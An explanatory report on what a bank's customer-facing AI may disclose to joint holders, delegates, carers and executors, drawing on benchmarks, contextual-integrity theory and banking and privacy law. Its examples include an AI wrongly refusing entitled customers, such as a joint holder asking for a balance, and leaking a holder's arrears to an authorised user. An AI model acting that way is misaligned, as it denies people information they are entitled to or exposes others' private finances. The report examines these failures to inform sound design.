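# Who a customer-facing AI may tell what about joint accounts and delegated access

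## Accounts with several people, and the two ways an answer can go wrong

A customer-facing AI is an AI system that a firm deploys to answer its customers and act on their accounts, by text or voice. Most of what bank customers ask it about is personal, such as a balance, a payment or the reason a card stopped working. When an account's only owner is asking, the system mainly has to verify their identity. But many accounts involve more than one person. Two people may own an account together, a daughter may run her father's account under a legal document, or a widow may be trying to find out what her husband left. The system then has to make a disclosure decision, which means deciding what it may tell the person asking about money that is partly or wholly somebody else's.

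### How the AI reaches account data

The language model in a bank's assistant works from the text of the conversation, written instructions from the bank, and a list of tools, which are small programs it can call to look something up or change something. The model does not store customers' records, so if answering a message requires account data, the AI verifies the person, calls a tool, reads the result and writes a reply.

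*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark, a test set with simulated customers, built around a fictional bank called Rho-Bank. The bank has 698 internal documents on products and procedures, including the permissions of joint account holders. The AI can reach the bank's database only through its tools, and it is instructed, "Do not leak any information about the user before they are verified." To be verified, the person must correctly give two of four details: date of birth, email, phone number and address. A full name or a user number is not enough. The AI then logs the check and need not repeat it in that conversation.

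In one of the sample conversations, a customer has lost a wallet with two debit cards in it. The customer gives an email address, a date of birth and a phone number. The AI finds the record, logs the verification, lists all the customer's accounts, finds the cards and freezes both. It then looks up credit cards without being asked, finds one, and asks whether it was in the wallet too. The customer had forgotten that it was.

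That is good service, but after one successful check the model can see the customer's accounts and cards, and what it includes in the reply depends largely on its own judgement. If the person typing had been a friend with authority over one of the two current accounts, the same remark would have told the friend about a credit card they had no right to know about.

*Governance at the Boundary* (2026) contains sample instructions for a retail bank's chat assistant. Anything the assistant writes as ordinary text goes straight to the customer. The case opens with a single customer number, so the AI has to find out from the customer or its tools whether anyone else is involved.

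A program outside the model can do some of the checking. In *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026), a benchmark for voice systems, an AI answers a utility company's billing line. Callers give an account number, a full name and one further detail: the last four digits of a card, a postal code or the amount of the last bill. A separate program compares these with the record, and no account tool runs until the program finds a match, so a persuasive caller cannot talk the model into opening the file. After that, the tools work only on the verified account, even if the model supplies a different account number. After a failed check, the caller learns how many attempts remain but not which detail was wrong. Three failures lock the check, but a transfer to a human is still available.

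This design is sound but has two gaps. The program can withhold a record from the model, but it cannot stop the model from making up an answer. It also determines only which account the conversation is about, not what one of two people on that account may hear about the other.

*FraudBench* (2026) reuses the Rho-Bank setting to test how well an AI resists fraudsters. Its 17 tools range from reads it classes as low-risk to consequential actions such as PIN changes and account transfers, and it treats identity verification as the most important safeguard. These priorities make sense for preventing theft, but on a shared account a read can do harm by itself. A list of card payments shows where a person shops, which clinic they visit and where they stayed last night, and the bank cannot take the list back once the AI has sent it.

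### How widely banks use such systems

Bank chatbots are older than the current language models. *Chatbots in consumer finance*, a report by the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, found that all ten of the country's largest commercial banks had one, and put the number of people who used a bank's chatbot in 2022 at over 98 million, about 37% of the US population. Many of these chatbots ran on fixed menus and keywords, but Capital One advertised that customers could use its chatbot, Eno, to check balances, review transactions and add authorised users, so a chatbot could already give a second person access to an account.

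The newer systems take questions in ordinary language. *Singapore banks up AI game in apps with expenses tracking* (Chee, 2026) describes AI chatbots in the apps of Trust Bank, DBS and OCBC. Customers can ask Trust Bank's chatbot about their card transactions as they would in conversation.

The European Banking Authority, the EU's banking regulator, reports in *Rising application of AI in EU banking and payments sector* (2025) that 55% of surveyed banks already used general-purpose AI or AI agents in consumer-facing processes. This figure includes fraud alerts and tools that assist human call-centre staff, so the share of banks with an AI that talks to customers directly is probably lower.

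*The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) found that 73% of the financial firms surveyed worldwide between October 2025 and January 2026 had AI customer support at the pilot stage or beyond. That total includes the 27% of firms that had fully deployed it and the 46% that were still piloting or developing it. The share was higher among financial technology firms (82%) than among traditional institutions (67%). These figures are a rough guide to banking because the firms volunteered, more than a third had 50 employees or fewer, and they included insurers and asset managers as well as banks.

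凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026) summarises a survey by the Bank of England and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, which about 100 firms completed and which covered every use of AI, including trading. It found that 80% of responding firms had deployed AI agents, but only 2% gave them a high degree of autonomy. Outside suppliers provided 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important. Only 24% of firms reported a deep understanding of such systems, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's assurances about safety. A bank that relies on such assurances may not know how its assistant handles questions about joint accounts until customers ask them.

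### The people around an account

The people who ask about an account have different relationships to it. Several of them are delegates. A delegate is a person or program allowed to see or operate someone else's account.

| Who is asking | Connection to the account | A typical question |
|---|---|---|
| Joint holder | Owns the account together with one or more others | Who took out £900 on Friday? |
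| Authorised user | A delegate whom the holder lets use a card or account without owning it | Why did the card stop working? |
| Holder of a power of attorney | Acts for the account holder under a legal document, within its stated limits | Has the care home fee gone out? |
| Personal representative | The executor or administrator with legal authority over a dead person's estate | What was the balance on the day of death? |
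| Adviser | An accountant, lawyer or debt adviser who helps the holder with a particular matter | How much interest did the account earn last year? |
| Carer | Looks after the holder day to day, with or without formal authority | Is there enough for the heating bill? |
| The customer's own AI agent | A program that the customer has set to deal with the bank | Which subscriptions renewed this month? |

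One person can hold several of these positions at once. A wife may be joint holder of the household account and an authorised user on her husband's credit card, but have no rights over his savings account. She may well ask about all three in one conversation. The positions also change, sometimes overnight. A son acting for his mother under a power of attorney loses that authority when she dies, and his sister may be the executor.

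Any list that a bank keeps leaves out two groups. Some people have a real need but no recorded role, such as a carer who has never seen a form or a widow in the first week after the death. Others appear in the records without ever contacting the bank, such as a friend who sent £50, a landlord, or a therapist named beside a monthly payment. An answer about the account can reveal information about them too.

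### Identity, entitlement and safety

Before answering any of these people, the AI needs to establish whether they are who they claim to be, what they are allowed to know, and whether it is safe to tell them now. An easy mistake is to treat the identity check as enough.

Ordinary identity verification is weakest among people who share a household. A husband knows his wife's date of birth, email, phone number and address, so he could pass Rho-Bank's check as her. On the utility line, a paper bill on the kitchen table would supply most of what a caller needs. Such a check also rewards dishonesty, because a daughter who says she is calling for her father may have no details of her own on file to match, but would get through if she pretended to be him.

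Passing the identity check as himself doesn't entitle the husband to know how much is in his wife's own savings account. Entitlement also depends on the information requested. An authorised user needs to know whether the card works and how much they can spend on it, but hardly needs to know the holder's salary. Rho-Bank's rule of one verification per conversation is reasonable for identity, provided nobody hands the phone to someone else. But entitlement must be checked for each question, because the next one may concern another account or another person. The law determines much of what each party may know, and a bank's own terms determine more.

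An answer can be unsafe even when identity and entitlement are both in order. A joint holder may ordinarily see every payment on the account, but if his partner left him last week because he was violent, and the newest payment is to a guesthouse in another town, showing it to him could reveal where she is. Another customer might ask for her own balances on speakerphone while the relative who controls her money stands beside her. A complete and accurate answer would tell him about the account she opened to get away from him. The same answer might do no harm if it were sent an hour later, in writing, to an address that only she can open. Safety is the hardest of the three to judge because an AI in a text chat has very little evidence about who else is in the room. A refusal can also be unsafe. Saying "I can't discuss that because of a protection note on the account" could put someone in danger.

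### Wrongful disclosure and wrongful withholding

Wrongful disclosure means telling someone what they were not entitled to know. Suppose a student is an authorised user on his father's credit card. The card fails in a shop, he asks the bank's AI assistant why, and it replies that the account is two payments behind and £6,400 in debt. The student had a fair claim to know that the card would not work, but it was up to his father whether to tell him about the arrears. The assistant could have said that the card could not be used at the moment and that the account holder could find out more.

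Wrongful withholding means refusing to tell someone something they were entitled to know. For example, a woman asks for the balance of an account she owns jointly with her husband. The assistant sees a second name on the record and replies that it cannot share information about other customers. She is entitled to the balance as an owner of the account, and refusing her protects nobody.

Refusing to answer can do harm, even though it looks safer than a wrongful disclosure, which is usually permanent. A later answer can often repair a refusal, but it often comes too late. A widow who cannot get the balance of a joint account does not know whether the mortgage payment will clear on Thursday, or whether she can pay the undertaker. A carer with proper authority who cannot get the balance may leave the heating off to be careful, or pay for it and overdraw the account. If the person has no authority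 yet, the AI may be right to withhold the balance, but it can still explain how to report a death or register as a delegate, since neither explanation reveals anything about the account.

Complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) show what happens to people when a chatbot can't help them. One cardholder tried to pay on the due date, got nowhere with a virtual assistant, and expected a late fee and a late mark on their credit record. Another person had received a debt collection notice from a company where they held no account, and the chat kept sending them to the login page: "I don't have an account, how can I login?" An executor or a carer is in much the same position, because they need to deal with an account that was never theirs. The complaints the CFPB quotes come from people angry enough to write in, so they aren't evidence of how common the problem is. The chatbots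 also failed mostly because of limited ability, not concern for privacy, though the customer can't tell the difference and pays the same fee either way.

Blanket refusal may not even protect privacy. A carer who is refused has a strong reason to log in with the customer's password, and the bank then cannot tell who is asking or limit what the carer sees.

Transferring the customer to a person can solve some of these problems, if the AI is allowed to do it. Under the rules Shi and colleagues set for the fictional Rho-Bank, the AI may offer a transfer when it cannot resolve a problem. If it assesses the problem as one it can resolve, it must try to help first, and it generally may not transfer an insistent customer until the fourth request. That is a mild annoyance for someone asking about cashback, but a newly bereaved customer would have to ask for a person four times if the AI wrongly assessed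 her case as one it could handle.

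## Contextual integrity: judging an information flow by its setting

Contextual integrity is a theory of privacy that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. Its central claim is that people care less about secrecy than about information going to the right person on the right terms. A woman who tells her bank her income to get a mortgage loses no privacy, but she would lose some if the bank told her brother the same figure. Most of the hard questions about a shared account are likewise about whether a disclosure is appropriate, which an identity check cannot settle.

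### Why "public" and "private" are too crude

Nissenbaum's article *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) began with surveillance in public places and argued that leading theories of privacy gave unsatisfactory answers about closed-circuit television, shopper cards and biometrics. Radics (2009) lays out the reasoning in the lecture *Privacy in Context*. US law relied on three principles: limit what government agents can find out, restrict access to sensitive information, and keep intruders out of private spaces. Many people would object to a company filming them as they walk down a street, but the filming breaks none of these principles, because the company isn't the government, a walk isn't sensitive information, and a street isn't a private space.

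Each principle sorts things into two categories, and bank records fit badly into either. The cashier, the card network and perhaps the next person in the queue know about a payment at a pharmacy, so it is hardly secret. If that made the payment public, the bank could tell anyone about it. If the payment were classed as private, the bank would have no obvious reason to show it to the customer's accountant. Nissenbaum's book *Privacy in Context* (2010), excerpted at length by Internet2, argues against the idea that information becomes "up for grabs" once its subject has shared it with anyone, because it matters who else might receive it.

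In the book, Nissenbaum also describes privacy as a right to live in a world where people's expectations about information are mostly met. She rejects the view that it is a right to control information about oneself. Under that view, either holder of a joint account could forbid the bank to show the other a statement.

### Contexts, norms and the five parameters

Nissenbaum defines a context as a structured social setting, such as health care, education or banking, with roles, typical activities, norms of behaviour, and purposes that explain those norms. She built on the political philosopher Michael Walzer's "spheres of justice", the idea that different parts of social life distribute their goods by different rules.

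The 2004 article described two kinds of norm. Norms of appropriateness govern which information belongs in a setting, so a mortgage adviser may ask about income but not religion. Norms of distribution govern where the information may go next. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)* (Zimmer, 2005) quotes Nissenbaum's claim that there are "no arenas of life not governed by norms of information flow", so a street or a shop has such norms too.

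In the book, a norm allows or forbids an information flow, which has five parameters:

- **Sender:** whoever passes the information on, here the bank's AI.
- **Recipient:** whoever gets it, described by role, such as joint holder or executor.
- **Subject:** the person whom the information is about.
- **Information type:** a balance, a payee's name, a home address.
- **Transmission principle:** the condition under which the information is passed on.

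The transmission principle is the least familiar of these. Nissenbaum's examples include confidentiality (the recipient may not pass the information on), consent, notice, need, entitlement, compulsion and sale. A bank relies on entitlement when it shows a customer her balance, and on compulsion when it answers a court order.

Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025) argue in *Position*, a critique of how computer scientists use the theory, that leaving out any one parameter makes the result inconclusive. For example, "May the bank reveal that a customer paid a clinic?" can't be answered until someone specifies the recipient and the terms.

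Under contextual integrity, some refusals to share information are also privacy failures. In a medical example from *Integrating Differential Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (2024), a doctor who betrays a confidence violates privacy, but so does an arrangement that stops patients from talking to their doctors about their health. By the same reasoning, a bank that wrongly withholds information breaches a norm just as it would by wrongly disclosing it, so it can't defend the refusal as protecting privacy.

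### One clinic payment, several people asking

Suppose Anna and Ben own a joint account, and on Tuesday Anna used her card to pay £180 to a clinic. Someone who has passed the identity check asks the bank's AI about the payment. Whoever asks, the sender is the AI, the main subject is Anna, and the information is the account entry, which shows the date, the amount and the clinic's name.

The verdicts below assume these ordinary norms, which the law or the account's terms could change. Joint holders may see the entries on their account. A carer with a mandate (written permission to operate the account for certain purposes) may see what those purposes require. An executor may see what is needed to settle the estate.

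| What changes | Recipient | Transmission principle | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | Anna, who paid | Entitlement: she owns the account and made the payment | Tell her |
| Recipient | Ben, the other holder | Entitlement: he owns the account too | Tell him the entry, without comment on Anna |
| Recipient | Carer with a mandate for household bills | Need: the bills have to be paid | Give the balance, withhold the entry |
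| Recipient | Executor, after Anna's death | Need: the estate has to be valued | Give the balance at death, withhold the entry |
| Principle | Ben | Confidentiality: the bank has agreed to hide Anna's movements from him for her safety | Withhold the entry, and the reason |
| Principle | Carer | Consent: Anna has asked the carer to query the charge | Tell the carer |
| Principle | Executor | Need: the clinic says Anna died without paying | Tell the executor |

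Changing the recipient from Anna to Ben does not change the verdict, but changing it to the carer or the executor reverses it. Because a new recipient usually brings new terms, the first four rows do not separate the effect of the recipient from the effect of the terms. The last three rows keep the same recipients and change only the terms. As a result, Ben loses access to the entry, while the carer and the executor gain it.

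Whether the reason for asking matters depends on the principle that governs the flow. Ben may see the entry even out of curiosity, because his claim rests on ownership, whereas a carer may see it only when they need to. An AI that asked Ben to justify his request would be applying the carer's norm to an owner.

Needing information for a task does not by itself give someone a right to it. In *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity*, Ebead, Formanek and Leibo (2026) distinguish whether the situation calls for the information from whether the person asking is its rightful recipient. In their example, a student's refund requires bank details, so the billing office may have them but a fellow student may not. Similarly, if the clinic owed Anna a refund, a neighbour who rang the bank to help sort it out would have a genuine reason to ask but no right to the entry. The language models in the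 paper's simulated conversations sometimes wrongly disclosed information in response to requests of this kind.

### Writing norms as logic

*Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (Barth, Datta, Nissenbaum and colleagues, 2006) expresses parts of the theory in formal logic. In its model, people and organisations act in roles and send each other messages, each containing a type of information about a subject. A positive norm permits a message if its condition holds, while a negative norm blocks a message unless its condition holds.

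DeYoung, Garg and colleagues (2010), in *Experiences in the Logical Specification of the HIPAA and GLBA Privacy Laws*, write the combined rule like this:

```
maysend(p₁, p₂, m)  =  (φ₁⁺ ∨ φ₂⁺ ∨ …)  ∧  (φ₁⁻ ∧ φ₂⁻ ∧ …)
```

Here p₁ may send message m to p₂ if at least one positive norm (φ⁺) permits it and it satisfies every negative norm (φ⁻). The sign ∨ means "or" and ∧ means "and". Breaking one negative norm stops the message, however many positive norms allow it. In the table, Ben's ownership satisfies a positive norm, but the message to him is blocked because it would break a negative norm, the bank's promise to Anna.

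Many conditions refer to earlier or later events. For example, a bank may be required to have already warned a customer, or to send her a notice within a year. The Economist's *The Logic of Privacy* (2007) explains that the logic treats words such as "previously" and "eventually" as operators, much as arithmetic treats plus and minus.

DeYoung and colleagues used a richer successor of the 2006 logic to formalise the disclosure rules of the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the US law on financial privacy. Under one of its clauses, a bank may not give a customer's nonpublic personal information to an unaffiliated company unless it has first given her the chance to refuse. In their notation, with the expressions for the two messages shortened to "notice" and "optout", the clause is this negative norm:

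```
↓x. activerole(p₁, institution)
    ∧ ¬activerole(p₂, affiliate(p₁))
    ∧ belongstorole(q, consumer(p₁))
    ∧ (t ∈ npi)
  ⊃
    (¬∃m″. optout(q, p₁, m″))
    S
    (↓y. (x ≥ y + c) ∧ ∃m′. notice(p₁, q, m′))
```

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| p₁, p₂, q | The sender, the recipient and the subject |
| t ∈ npi | The information t is of the type "nonpublic personal information" |
| activerole | Someone is acting in a role at this moment |
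| belongstorole | Someone holds a role, whether or not they are acting in it now |
| institution, affiliate(p₁), consumer(p₁) | A financial institution, a company affiliated with it, and its customer |
| ¬, ∃ | "Not" and "there is" |
| ⊃ | If everything before this sign is true, what follows must be true as well |
| ↓x, ↓y | Labels for two moments: x is now, y is when the bank sent the notice |
| c | The shortest time the customer must have to respond |
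| m′, m″ | The bank's notice, and the customer's message refusing |
| A S B | "Since": B was true at some past moment, and A has been true from then until now |

Suppose the bank wants to tell an unrelated insurer about Anna's clinic payment on 1 June, and c is 30 days. The bank must have sent her a notice by 2 May, and she must not have refused since. If she refused on 20 May, the norm blocks the message. In the formula, p₁, p₂, q and t are four of the five parameters, and everything after the ⊃ is the fifth, the transmission principle.

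The exercise exposed details that are easy to miss in the statute. The Act counts a customer's legal representative as the customer, so DeYoung and colleagues needed a special form of "send" that lets a representative stand in for the customer. They also found a loophole in the Act, which limits how a company that gets data directly from a bank can pass it on but does not limit the next company in the chain.

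The two laws they formalised also have opposite defaults. HIPAA, the US health privacy law, yielded 58 positive norms and 7 negative ones, and it forbids whatever it does not permit. Gramm-Leach-Bliley yielded only negative norms, so it permits whatever it does not forbid. As far as these two laws go, the clinic needs a rule that permits it to disclose Anna's visit, while the bank may disclose its record of the visit unless a rule forbids it.

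Encoding the law, however, is not the same as encoding privacy norms. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu point out that photographing a stranger on a train may be legal and still violate their privacy. The insurer formula does not determine what Anna's bank should tell Ben, so the bank would have to write further norms for the household.

Some conditions are also hard to automate. A program can look up whether Anna opted out, but not whether the carer really needs the entry. DeYoung and colleagues left people to judge purposes, beliefs and whether a free-text message contains a given type of information. They still estimated that 12 of the 15 Gramm-Leach-Bliley clauses needed little or no auditing of each message. *Understanding and Protecting Privacy*, by Datta, Blocki and colleagues, describes an algorithm that marks each fact as true, false or unknown, checks as much of the policy as it can, and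 outputs the rest for later checking. This suits a bank's AI better than a forced yes or no, because the AI can respond to an "unknown" by asking a question or bringing in a colleague.

### When one record concerns two people

The clinic payment is about Anna and also about Ben, whose money helped pay for it. *IDP-Bench* (Hussain, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) studies such interdependent information, where one person's privacy depends on what others share. It adds "secondary subjects", the other people whom the same record exposes, to the five parameters. The language models it tested often failed to identify these secondary subjects.

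Information can be interdependent in two ways. Some records, such as a group photo or a joint bank statement, involve several people directly. In other cases, the people resemble each other, so a fact about one is evidence about another. If Anna's clinic tests for inherited diseases, her payment hints at the health of her sister, who may not be a customer of the bank.

Such hints call for some restraint. *Countering Privacy Nihilism* (2025) criticises the belief that AI can infer everything from everything, and argues that statistical patterns in convenient data often reveal little about the trait in question. The clinic's name on a statement shows where Anna's money went, but the AI could only guess from it that she is pregnant. If the AI shared that guess with Ben, it could reveal something Anna had told nobody or start a false rumour.

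DeYoung and colleagues' formulas require every piece of information about every subject in a message to satisfy the norms. If the norm were that each subject must consent, Anna and Ben could each stop the other from seeing statements, and the account would be unworkable. Entitlement is the more sensible principle for ordinary entries, and consent should be required only for anything beyond them. The AI can also give part of an answer, telling the carer that £180 left the account on Tuesday, if the carer needs to know that to handle the bills, but not where the money went.

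### Objections, and Nissenbaum's test for changing a norm

Norms about money differ between households and between partners. Some couples read each other's statements, while others share an account only for the rent and would think it rude to ask about anything else. Anna may regard her health spending as her own business, while Ben may think shared money means no secrets. Critics add that the context itself is open to dispute, since Anna and Ben are a couple as well as bank customers, and each setting has its own norms.

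Nissenbaum first identifies the prevailing context at a familiar level, such as health care, and then considers narrower contexts nested within it. When a bank answers a question, the prevailing context is banking. The bank can apply the terms that both holders accepted when they opened the account and leave the couple to settle the rest. This works well for entries on a statement, but less well when the terms don't cover the question, for instance if Ben asks the AI why Anna has been spending more lately. *Contextual Integrity through the Lens of Computer Science*, which Nissenbaum co-wrote, identifies many theoretical gaps that appeared when computer scientists applied the theory.

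Established norms can also be unjust. Many people once assumed that a husband would oversee his wife's money, and a bank that told him about her account would have done what everyone except her expected. Nissenbaum concedes that a theory based only on existing norms is "inherently conservative". She responds with a nine-step test, under which a departure from an established norm counts as a violation unless someone can show that the new practice is morally better.

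Suppose a bank's AI starts answering a new kind of question from either joint holder, such as "How much has Anna spent on her health this year?" The first four steps are to describe the practice as information flows, then identify the context, the subjects, senders and recipients, and the transmission principles. The fifth is to find the established norms and see where the practice departs from them. Ben, the other holder, could always read the statements, so the people and the transmission principles are unchanged. But the type of information is new, because the AI gives a profile of one person's health spending instead of a list of payments. At the sixth step, that change makes the practice a prima facie violation.

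The seventh step is to weigh harms, threats to autonomy and freedom, and effects on power, justice and equality. A controlling partner would gain a good deal from such summaries. The eighth is to ask how the practice serves the purposes of the context. A joint account exists so that two people can manage shared money, and a household total for health would serve that purpose about as well as the summary about Anna. The ninth is to make a recommendation, which here would be to offer the household total and refuse the summary. The same test can also justify dropping an old norm, such as the husband's oversight, which would fail on equality and autonomy.

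One weakness of the test is that it starts only when somebody notices a departure from the norm. A firm that widens its disclosures a little at a time can shift customers' expectations at each step, until a practice they would once have rejected becomes the norm. A bank could guard against this by comparing its AI's answers not only with last month's practice but also with the norms it wrote down several years ago.

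Another objection is that the theory describes information flows without ranking the claims behind them. Ben has a claim to know where his money went, and Anna has a claim to keep a medical visit private. The five parameters describe both claims accurately but don't determine which should prevail. The seventh step lists many values but doesn't rank them.

Nissenbaum replies that we should look to the purposes of the context. Doctors must report certain diseases to public health officials, and she finds this acceptable because it supports the values of health care, not because other people's interests generally outweigh the patient's. The purpose of a joint account is to manage shared money, which clearly supports telling Ben the amount. The case for telling him the clinic's name is less clear, though he might need it to recognise a fraudulent payment. Reasonable people could apply her approach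 to this case and still disagree.

The formal version does rank norms, since a flow that breaks one negative norm is ruled out however many positive norms allow it. This ranking favours refusal, so it needs to be balanced by a duty to answer, which the logic can also express. HIPAA, for example, typically gives a health provider 30 days to respond when a patient asks for their records. A bank could write a similar norm for joint account holders. But if its duty to answer Ben and its promise to protect Anna apply to the same payment, the AI cannot satisfy both, so someone at the bank has to decide beforehand which takes priority.

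## What banking and privacy law lets a bank tell, and to whom

The law already settles some of these priorities. It mostly forbids disclosures and only sometimes gives anyone a right to an answer, so a bank can obey every rule and still not tell a customer something they need to know.

### The duty of confidence

The leading English case is the Court of Appeal's *Tournier v National Provincial and Union Bank of England* (1924). In 1922 a Mr Tournier had an overdraft of just over £9, which he agreed to repay at £1 a week, but he stopped after three payments. Another customer of the same branch then gave him a cheque for £45, which Tournier signed over to someone else instead of paying in. When the cheque came back to the branch, the manager asked the bank that had collected it who had received the money, and learned that it was a bookmaker.

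The bank manager rang Tournier's new employer to ask for his home address. During the call he told two directors that Tournier owed the bank money, had not answered its letters, and had been sent a cheque that ended up with a bookmaker. The employer did not renew Tournier's three-month contract. Tournier sued the bank and appealed after losing at trial, where the jury found that the manager had spoken on a "reasonable and proper occasion".

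The Court of Appeal held that a bank's contract with its customer includes an implied promise of secrecy. The bank may not tell third parties the state of the account, any of the customer's transactions, or anything else it learns about the customer through keeping the account. It may disclose this information only if the law compels it to, it has a public duty to, its own interests require it, or the customer consents.

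The judges disagreed about whether the bank broke its promise to Tournier by mentioning the bookmaker. The bank had learned of the bookmaker through the account of the customer who wrote the cheque, so Lord Justice Scrutton thought it had broken only its promise to that customer. Lords Justices Bankes and Atkin held that it had also broken its promise to Tournier, because it learned the fact as a banker while he was a customer. Their majority view matters for an AI that can search many accounts. If Ben sends his sister £300 a month from his own account and she uses the same bank, the payment appears in Ben's records, but the bank owes his sister secrecy about it too.

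Whether someone is a "third person" depends on the account. Ben is a customer for the joint account, but a third person when he asks about a savings account that Anna owns alone.

### The four exceptions, tried on a chatbot

Suppose a man tells the bank's AI that he is a police officer and pastes in a court order for Anna's savings statements. A genuine order would compel the bank to hand over the records it covers, but the AI can't reliably tell whether this one is genuine. It should pass the document to the bank's legal team without confirming that Anna has an account.

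A neighbour might write that Anna is about to send her savings to a fraudster. If the bank has a public duty to tell anyone what it can see on her account, that would be the police, not the neighbour. The AI can pass the warning to the fraud team without telling the neighbour anything about her.

The exception for the bank's own interests applies only when protecting them requires the disclosure, as when a bank sues over an overdraft and has to state the amount. Tournier's manager was trying to recover a debt, and the court still found a breach. In an earlier example, a student asked why his father's credit card had failed, and the AI told him about the arrears. The bank might hope that the son would press his father to pay, but it can seek payment by writing to the father instead.

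Most disclosures to delegates depend on consent. Anna may give it expressly, by signing a mandate for her carer, or by implication, by opening an account on terms that let both holders see the entries. Either kind of consent has limits, so permission to ask about household bills doesn't extend to her savings. Ben's knowing her password isn't evidence that she agreed to anything. An AI should therefore look for a record of consent and its scope rather than infer consent from how familiar someone seems with the account.

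Consent also only releases the bank from its promise to Anna. It does not by itself oblige the bank to answer the carer.

### Data protection in the EU and the UK

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the UK's version of it protect any living person whom the data identifies, whether or not that person is a customer. The duty of confidence protects Anna, while data-protection law protects both Anna and the therapist whose name appears beside her monthly payment.

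A bank needs a lawful basis, one of a fixed list of legal grounds, for everything it does with personal data. When it tells Anna her balance, the basis is its contract with her. When it obeys a court order, the basis is a legal obligation. For a disclosure to someone else, the bank might rely on legitimate interests, but it must then weigh the reason for disclosing against the interests of the person the data is about. In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added a basis that does not require this weighing, for certain listed purposes that include preventing crime and safeguarding vulnerable people. The disclosure must still be necessary for the purpose.

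Purpose limitation means that a bank may not use data for a purpose incompatible with the one it collected the data for. The bank records Anna's card payments to run the account, and showing an entry to a joint holder fits that purpose. Compiling a profile of her health spending for Ben is much harder to justify, especially because health data needs an additional legal ground. The same principle limits how a bank may use chat transcripts, for example to train a model.

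The security principle requires a bank to protect personal data against unauthorised access and disclosure. If its AI tells the wrong person Anna's balance, that is a personal data breach. The bank must notify the regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach, unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk, and must also tell Anna if the risk to her is high. To do either, the bank needs records of what its AI tells people and a way to find mistakes.

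UK data-protection law also gives people a right to a copy of the personal information an organisation holds about them, according to *A guide to subject access* by the regulator, the ICO. They can ask in writing, aloud or through social media, and someone with the right authority can ask on their behalf. A customer who types "show me everything you have about me" into a bank's chat window has therefore very probably made a valid request. The bank must respond within one month, or within three if the request is complex or the person has made several. An AI that replies "I can't help with that" may cause the bank to miss the deadline.

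Other people's rights limit this right. According to the ICO's *Exemptions*, an organisation need not provide information to the extent that doing so would reveal something about another person, unless that person has consented or it is reasonable to disclose it without consent. In the ICO's example, an employee asks for her personnel file, which names managers and colleagues, and the employer has to weigh her right against theirs.

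Anna might ask for the notes of every call about the joint account, including one in which Ben told the bank he was worried about her drinking. The note is about Anna, so she has a claim to it, but it also records what Ben said in confidence. An AI should log the request and leave the decision about releasing the note to trained staff. It should also avoid replies such as "I can't show you the note from Ben", which reveal that he called. The ICO allows an organisation to neither confirm nor deny that it holds information if confirming it would defeat the exemption for withholding it.

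### Consent through use

A bank's AI can also pass customer information to the companies that supply its technology. Revolut, which provides banking through an app, offers an AI assistant that analyses customers' spending and helps them budget. Revolut's notice says that customers who use the assistant consent to the disclosure of relevant information, including what their contract calls "client secrets", to Revolut's "technology partners". It also says that using the assistant counts as "an express waiver of banking secrecy for these interactions".

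This might satisfy the English duty of confidence, which accepts implied consent. The GDPR sets a higher standard, under which consent must be a free, specific, informed and unambiguous choice. In Revolut's favour, customers don't have to use the assistant, and the notice limits the disclosure to the data needed for each request. But someone who asks how much they spent on groceries may not realise that they are waiving anything by asking. A separate button with a short explanation beside it would be better evidence of a choice.

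If Ben asks such an assistant to analyse the household's spending from a joint account, he can waive secrecy for himself but has no obvious power to waive it for Anna. The waiver also covers only Revolut's technology partners, so it would not let the AI tell Ben or Anna about the other's private account.

The notice directs customers to a human agent for sensitive topics that require detailed personal or transactional information. This is a sensible precaution, but it relies on customers recognising a sensitive topic before they type.

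### The US privacy rule

The main federal rule, *Privacy of Consumer Financial Information (Regulation P)* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011), implements the privacy part of the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act. It covers people who use financial services for personal, family or household purposes, so it doesn't protect information about business accounts.

Its general clause on sharing with unaffiliated outsiders, which DeYoung and colleagues turned into a formula, requires the bank to first give the consumer notice and a chance to opt out. If the notice is sent by post, thirty days is enough time to opt out. This procedure suits a bank that wants to share data with a marketing company, but it would be absurd to make a customer's attorney wait thirty days to find out whether the customer's rent payment has gone out.

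Regulation P therefore lets a bank skip the opt-out procedure for some disclosures, including those the consumer consents to or directs. The bank may also disclose information to "persons holding a legal or beneficial interest relating to the consumer", and to "persons acting in a fiduciary or representative capacity" on the consumer's behalf. A person with a beneficial interest has a right to benefit from property, even if someone else holds it for them. A fiduciary, such as a trustee, has a legal duty to act in another person's interest. Another exception lets the bank send a statement or other record to the consumer's agent.

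All of these exceptions allow a bank to disclose information without notice and opt-out, but none requires it to. If an AI refuses to tell a daughter with a valid power of attorney the balance, she cannot use the exception to demand it and would have to rely on other law, such as her state's statute on powers of attorney. The exceptions also do not limit disclosure to what she needs for her task. If her authority covers only her father's utility bills, the power of attorney and the bank's own policy have to supply that limit. A programmer who turned the exception into "if representative, disclose" would be mistaking the most the law permits for what it requires.

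Regulation P also includes an example about joint accounts. John and Mary share a current account, and their bank lets each of them opt out of information sharing separately. If John opts out and Mary doesn't, the bank may share information about Mary with outsiders, but not information about John or about the two of them jointly. The example covers only sharing with outsiders, so it doesn't settle whether John may ask the AI about Mary's payments.

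States may give consumers more protection. Xian, Kumar and colleagues note in *Layered, Overlapping, and Inconsistent* (2025) that California, for instance, requires explicit consent for some marketing-related sharing. They collected the privacy policies of more than 2,000 large US banks and found that 45.3% had more than one. Of those, 55.2% indicated in their federal notice that they didn't share data with third parties for marketing, but disclosed such sharing in another policy. The documents can differ in scope, so a mismatch isn't necessarily illegal. Still, an AI that looked only at the federal notice could give a customer a false answer about where her data goes.

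### Lying to get someone else's information

Federal law also prohibits obtaining another person's customer information, or trying to, through a false statement to an "officer, employee, or agent" of a financial institution. Lying to the customer to get the information is illegal too, as is giving the institution's staff or agents a document known to be forged or stolen. Anyone who knowingly and intentionally violates these prohibitions can go to prison for up to five years, or ten in aggravated cases.

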